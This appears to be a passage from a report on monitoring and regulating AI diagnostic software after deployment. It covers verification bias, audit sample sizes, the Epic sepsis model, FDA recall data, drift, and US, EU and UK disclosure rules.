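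A trial's average can still hide a serious failure in a small group. The AI group had roughly 420 cancers, including both those found at screening and interval cancers. A form that makes up 2% of cancers would account for about eight of them. If the software led radiologists to miss four that they would otherwise have found, there would be four more interval cancers, far too few to distinguish from chance. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across groups defined by age and breast density, which they could check because these groups are common and easy to record. They could not do the same for a form of cancer that nobody had labelled.

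Manufacturers can also release several versions of their software before researchers finish a trial of one. The last participants joined MASAI in December 2022, and its interval cancer results were published more than three years later. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way can have different flaws, so good trial results for one version do not guarantee that the next will perform as well. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update would be impractical. Running the old and new versions on stored mammograms from women who later had interval cancers would be much cheaper, but it would not show how radiologists respond to the new version.

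Results may differ in other countries as well. The Straits Times notes that MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and that most of its radiologists were experienced. The experiments on automation bias suggest that less experienced radiologists would be more easily misled. In MASAI's control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Where only one does, as is usual in the United States, the software would support a different process and need a different comparison.

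Tests of the software without radiologists give another reason for caution about using it in new places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined many such tests and found an average AUC of about 0.89. But it estimates that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither publication year nor study design explains the variation. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* therefore recommends that any programme adopting such software calibrate and test it locally.

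There is not yet a trial like MASAI for tissue detectors in pathology. Articulate Pro shows that specialists can use one in ordinary practice without an obvious change in their overall pattern of diagnoses, but it cannot show how many cancers both the specialists and the software missed. Hospitals could find some of these by following patients with benign biopsies and counting those later diagnosed with cancer. This would take many patients and several years. Because a new biopsy might find a tumour that the first needle did not sample, someone would also have to re-read the original slides to check whether the cancer was visible on them.

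## Monitoring after deployment and disclosure rules

A hospital may go on using the software for years after a trial ends, with new scanners, stains and versions of the program. Pathologists would soon notice if the software raised more false alarms, but they might never find out that it was missing more cancers.

### Why misses stay hidden

Suppose a laboratory runs the detector at setting A from the earlier example and reports unflagged slides automatically. Of 10,000 slides, 100 contain cancer, and the detector flags 95 of those 100. Pathologists examine only flagged slides, so they see 95 cancers and no misses, and the laboratory calculates a sensitivity of 100%. If the true sensitivity fell to 80%, they would see 80 cancers, and the laboratory would still calculate 100%.

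Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It arises when people check a test's positive results more thoroughly than its negative ones. Having a pathologist open every slide reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, because a wrong result that she accepts counts as correct, as it did in Articulate Pro.

Some misses come to light because the patient returns. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose heart scan analysis came back negative in 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan revealed that the first result was a false negative. The company blamed an analyst's mistake rather than its software. A missed tumour, however, may take years to cause symptoms. By then the patient may be at another hospital, whose doctors have little reason to ask for the old slide.

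### How many slides to re-read

A laboratory can look for misses by re-reading slides that the detector called normal. If a share $p$ of those slides hides disease, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen slides include at least one miss is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

which is the 3/n bound turned round. If one normal-looking slide in 1,000 hides disease, someone has to re-read about 3,000 slides for a 95% chance of finding even one miss. At one to five minutes a slide, that is 50 to 250 hours of work. If the re-reader would herself overlook one hidden cancer in five, the number rises to about 3,750.

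The laboratory would learn little from finding one miss in 3,000 slides, because that result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about one in 540 to one in 118,000. It would need to re-read about 9,000 slides to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

An audit can save time by concentrating on slides that scored just below the threshold. If the top-scoring tenth of the unflagged slides contained half of the misses, 600 slides from that tenth would give the same 95% chance. But this finds only misses that scored near the threshold. The crushed high-grade prostate cancers that Blilie and colleagues found had very low scores, so such an audit would probably have passed over them. A sensible audit would include some slides from the whole range of scores.

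### The Epic sepsis model

Errors should be easier to detect in a program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, than in one for cancer screening. A patient with sepsis usually becomes visibly ill within days, and the hospital records it. Yet hospitals used one sepsis program for about three years before anyone published an independent test of it.

Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released the sepsis prediction program in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was a form of logistic regression. A person could have read its weights if Epic had published them, so the program was opaque mainly because Epic kept them secret.

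Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the program on almost 40,000 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76–0.83 that Epic had reported. The program raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* adds that the program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. At these rates, 1,000 patients would generate nearly 200 alerts, just over 20 of them correct, and more than 40 patients with sepsis would get no alert.

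Much of the gap came from the reference standard. Epic had trained the program on sepsis cases that doctors had recognised, dated from when they recognised them. The program also used antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. It could therefore get credit for detecting sepsis that a doctor had found first. The Michigan team excluded scores calculated after a doctor had intervened. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other external tests.

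Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it replaced the model. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company's explanation that it developed the first version before the international definition of sepsis it now uses existed. The new version is a more complex model built from decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own records.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82–0.92 compared with 0.65–0.84 for the old one, but it is harder to interpret. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or raised many extra false alerts. Even at the right thresholds, 74–87% of alerts were false. The test excluded 10–30% of sepsis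 cases at each site because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

The maker repaired the system because the Michigan study made its failure public. In August 2025, four years after the study, 95 health care organisations were using the repaired version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Outside researchers cannot test every product, so regulators also rely on reports from makers and users. The FDA keeps a database of recalls and another of adverse events, called MAUDE.

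*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events among 950 AI devices, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of all the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

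*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), covers 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices for which this information was missing had a recall hazard 1.39 times as high as devices with a study (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52), so it is unclear whether missing evidence is associated with more recalls.

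Neither study provides much evidence about tissue detectors. About three-quarters of the devices that Ren and colleagues examined were for radiology, while pathology was one of several fields that together accounted for 74 devices. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. A low recall rate for software may also mean that nobody noticed the errors. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so these figures may omit some failures that makers corrected.

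Adverse-event reports are even less informative. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a pool of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. These are not necessarily the worst products, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The database also does not record how often anyone used a device, so nobody can calculate an error rate. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Two reports recorded a death, but there was no sign in either case that the device had contributed.

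The reporting rules also suit broken hardware better than diagnostic software. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. But a detector with a stated sensitivity of 95% is expected to miss one cancer in 20, so it is unclear whether any particular miss is a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. The device is miscalibrated, but no single patient's result would prove it. Doctors who find a program useless may also ignore it without filing a report.

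In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching entry in MAUDE or in a collection of European safety notices, so someone watching both databases would have received no warning from them about roughly half of the devices.

### When the machine changes

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change, for example because a laboratory buys a new scanner. Concept drift occurs when the relation between the input and the right answer changes, for example because pathologists redefine a diagnosis.

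The clearest measurement comes from mammography, where *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a change in the type of X-ray machine doubled the share of women whom the software would have recalled. The data used to set the software's threshold were eight years older than the data used in the prospective test, and the screening services had introduced the new machine in between. Human readers had also become more specific over that time, so the software looked worse by comparison even where it had not changed. Most earlier studies could not have detected the effect of changing machines because, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out, they tested one algorithm at one site with one machine.

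A doubled recall rate is hard to overlook. A new machine that lowered every score would be more dangerous, because the software would recall fewer women and staff might welcome the drop. For tissue, the nearest evidence comes from the Spanish hospital where Hernandez and colleagues' detectors flagged almost every benign slide. That shift occurred when the detectors were used at a different hospital, but a similar one could occur within a single laboratory that replaces its scanner and changes its stain.

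### Four ways to monitor a detector

A laboratory can look for such changes in several ways. The table shows what each would reveal if sensitivity fell from 95% to 80% in a laboratory that runs setting A on 10,000 slides a year and does not read the unflagged ones.

| What the laboratory counts | At 95% | At 80% | When the fall would become clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides flagged in a year | 590 | 575 | Probably never |
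| Misses among 100 stored slides with known cancer | 5 | 20 | The same day, if the cause affects those slides |
| Misses found in a year by re-reading a random tenth of unflagged slides | 0.5 | 2 | After three or four years |
| Cancers missed in a year that could later surface in a registry | 5 | 20 | When patients fall ill, often years later |

**Tracking the flag rate** is the cheapest method and needs no diagnoses. Software counts the slides flagged each week, by scanner and tissue type, and warns staff when the count moves outside its usual range. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts this way before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. If specificity fell from 95% to 90%, the flag count would nearly double, and this laboratory would notice within a week or two. The drop from 590 to 575, however, would be hard to detect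 because it is smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year (a standard deviation of about 24).

**Re-validation** means testing the detector again whenever something changes. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that each laboratory keep a small "challenge set" of its own slides that covers variations in staining, section thickness, scanner and artefacts. Staff run the detector on this set before its first use and after each major change. For a new scanner, they scan the same slides on both machines and compare the scores. For new software, they run both versions on the same scans. For a new stain, they need freshly cut sections from stored tissue, because the slides in the set already carry the old stain.

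Re-validation gives the fastest warning that a system has become worse at detecting cancer, but only after a change that someone knows about, and a supplier may alter a dye without telling the laboratory. The test set also has to include cases that the change affects, and a small set will contain few rare cancers. A laboratory can supplement re-validation by running two versions side by side on new patients, as the four health systems in the sepsis study did when they kept the old model scoring patients silently after the new one took over the alerts.

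**Random re-reading** is the only one of these methods that can find an unsuspected kind of miss in current patients before they fall ill. The laboratory randomly selects slides that the detector classified as normal and mixes in some flagged slides, so that the pathologist doesn't know which kind she is reading. A second pathologist settles any disagreement. In the example, re-reading a tenth of the slides takes about 940 readings a year. The chance of finding at least one miss is 88% if sensitivity has fallen to 80%, but it is 41% even if sensitivity is still 95%, so a single miss is only weak evidence of a decline. Several hospitals that use the same detector could pool their audits to learn sooner whether sensitivity has fallen.

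**Linkage to a cancer registry** checks normal results against later diagnoses, as screening programmes do when they count interval cancers. The laboratory sends the registry a list of patients with normal results, and the registry identifies those who have since developed cancer. Pathologists then re-read the original slides to see whether the tumour was already visible. Linkage works less well for Dr A, whose patients already have breast cancer. A missed lymph-node metastasis would show up as a recurrence, and registries often record recurrences less completely than new cancers. Drug treatment or radiotherapy might also prevent the recurrence and so hide the miss.

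### What the United States requires

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues note that this route does not require a prospective test in patients. A maker can often rely instead on stored images with known diagnoses.

Makers can also submit a plan to the FDA for future software updates, describing the changes they intend to make, how they will test them and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and a further version in August 2025. The guidance covers labelling duties and when a change still needs a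 new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Such plans can speed up repairs. Under the older practice, a maker might have left a known flaw in place to avoid the paperwork. But a retrained model can have new flaws even if its average accuracy is unchanged, so a good plan should require the maker to compare the two versions slide by slide and look at the cancers that only the old version caught.

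In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Its 67 pages cover user interfaces, risks and data (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the draft encourages makers to describe the model's design openly, validate it on representative populations and monitor it for drift. Following this advice would address several of the gaps in the evidence on detectors, but the guidance is not yet final. Taylor (2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even then, it will be a recommendation that does not legally bind makers.

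In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, such as programs that write reports. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could work for errors that users notice, but it would work poorly for missed cancers unless the FDA also required random re-reading or follow-up of patients, because the present reporting system would not reveal most of these misses.

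### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a cancer detector must meet the rules for either medical devices or in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body. Both sets of rules require makers to monitor their products after sale, and makers of medical devices must also issue public safety notices when they take corrective action.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes most AI medical devices. Makers will have to give users instructions that state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances affect this and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. They must design it so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and resist the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also build in automatic logging, and collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as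 it is in use.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL all give the 2028 date.

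Products already on the market may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act has a grace period for existing systems. A detector that goes on sale before August 2028 can remain exempt from the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design. A hospital could be using a detector in 2030 even though the AI Act has never required its maker to publish the circumstances that make it less accurate.

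The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software under general medical device law. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. More specific rules are still under discussion. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes British and American officials comparing their plans for regulating generative AI at a conference in Boston.

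### How much makers publish

Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Windecker and colleagues, which found public reports of clinical performance studies for only about half of the AI devices the FDA had authorised. Many of those reports lacked the detail a hospital would need to judge whether the results apply to its own patients. In Ren and colleagues' own data, 505 of 903 devices had a clinical performance study, 218 had none, and the information was missing for 180. Only 91 had a published study of how the makers developed and trained the model.

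Subgroup results are scarcer. Babic and colleagues write that the makers of most devices on the US market do not disclose the demographic make-up of their test patients, so a hospital cannot tell which subgroups they tested. Bani cites market surveys in which only a minority of commercial AI pathology products had peer-reviewed validation on outside data.

These studies mostly recorded whether makers had published a test and who was tested. A hospital would also want to know which failures the maker has already found. Paige Prostate's FDA record gives its sensitivity and specificity on 728 slides, but Dr A would learn more from a list of its misses, like the one Evans and colleagues compiled for IGUANA even though no approval process required it.

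### The case against fuller disclosure

Makers have reasons to resist disclosure. Collecting and labelling slides is expensive, and publishing training methods in full could help competitors copy them. This is a fair objection to publishing a model's parameters or training data, but a weak one to publishing test results. Epic could have reported how its sepsis model performed at ten outside hospitals without revealing the model's weights. A regulator that needs more information can inspect it in confidence.

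Cost is a more serious objection. Few small companies could collect the roughly 300 examples of each rare cancer needed to show a miss rate below 1%. But stating that the test set contained four signet-ring cancers, or none, costs almost nothing. Babic and colleagues discuss a proposal by Gerke for labels on AI devices, similar to nutrition labels on food, that would list the groups on which the makers trained and tested the software. A pathologist who read that a detector had not been trained or tested on any signet-ring cancers would know to check for them herself.

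Makers also complain about duplicated rules. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, asked the EU to put the AI Act's requirements into existing device law so that makers would face one procedure instead of two. The request was unsuccessful, although makers of industrial AI won an exemption. The complaint is reasonable, since staff who complete two sets of paperwork about the same risk could spend some of that time testing the product. A single procedure would serve patients equally well if it kept the duties to disclose and to monitor.

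Delay can harm patients as well. If a detector finds cancers that pathologists miss, patients go without that benefit during another year of tests. Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the FDA grants a clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Patients would get a promising product early, and the maker would have a strong reason to finish the study. For a cancer detector, the confirmatory data would have to include slides that the software called normal, or the study would have the same verification bias as ordinary use.

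Disclosing failures can put an honest company at a disadvantage. If one maker lists ten known failures and its rival lists none, a hospital may buy from the rival, whose product could be worse. This is more likely when reporting is voluntary. If regulators required every maker to report in the same format, including how many cases of each kind it had tested, a hospital could tell a product with few failures from one whose maker had hardly looked for them.
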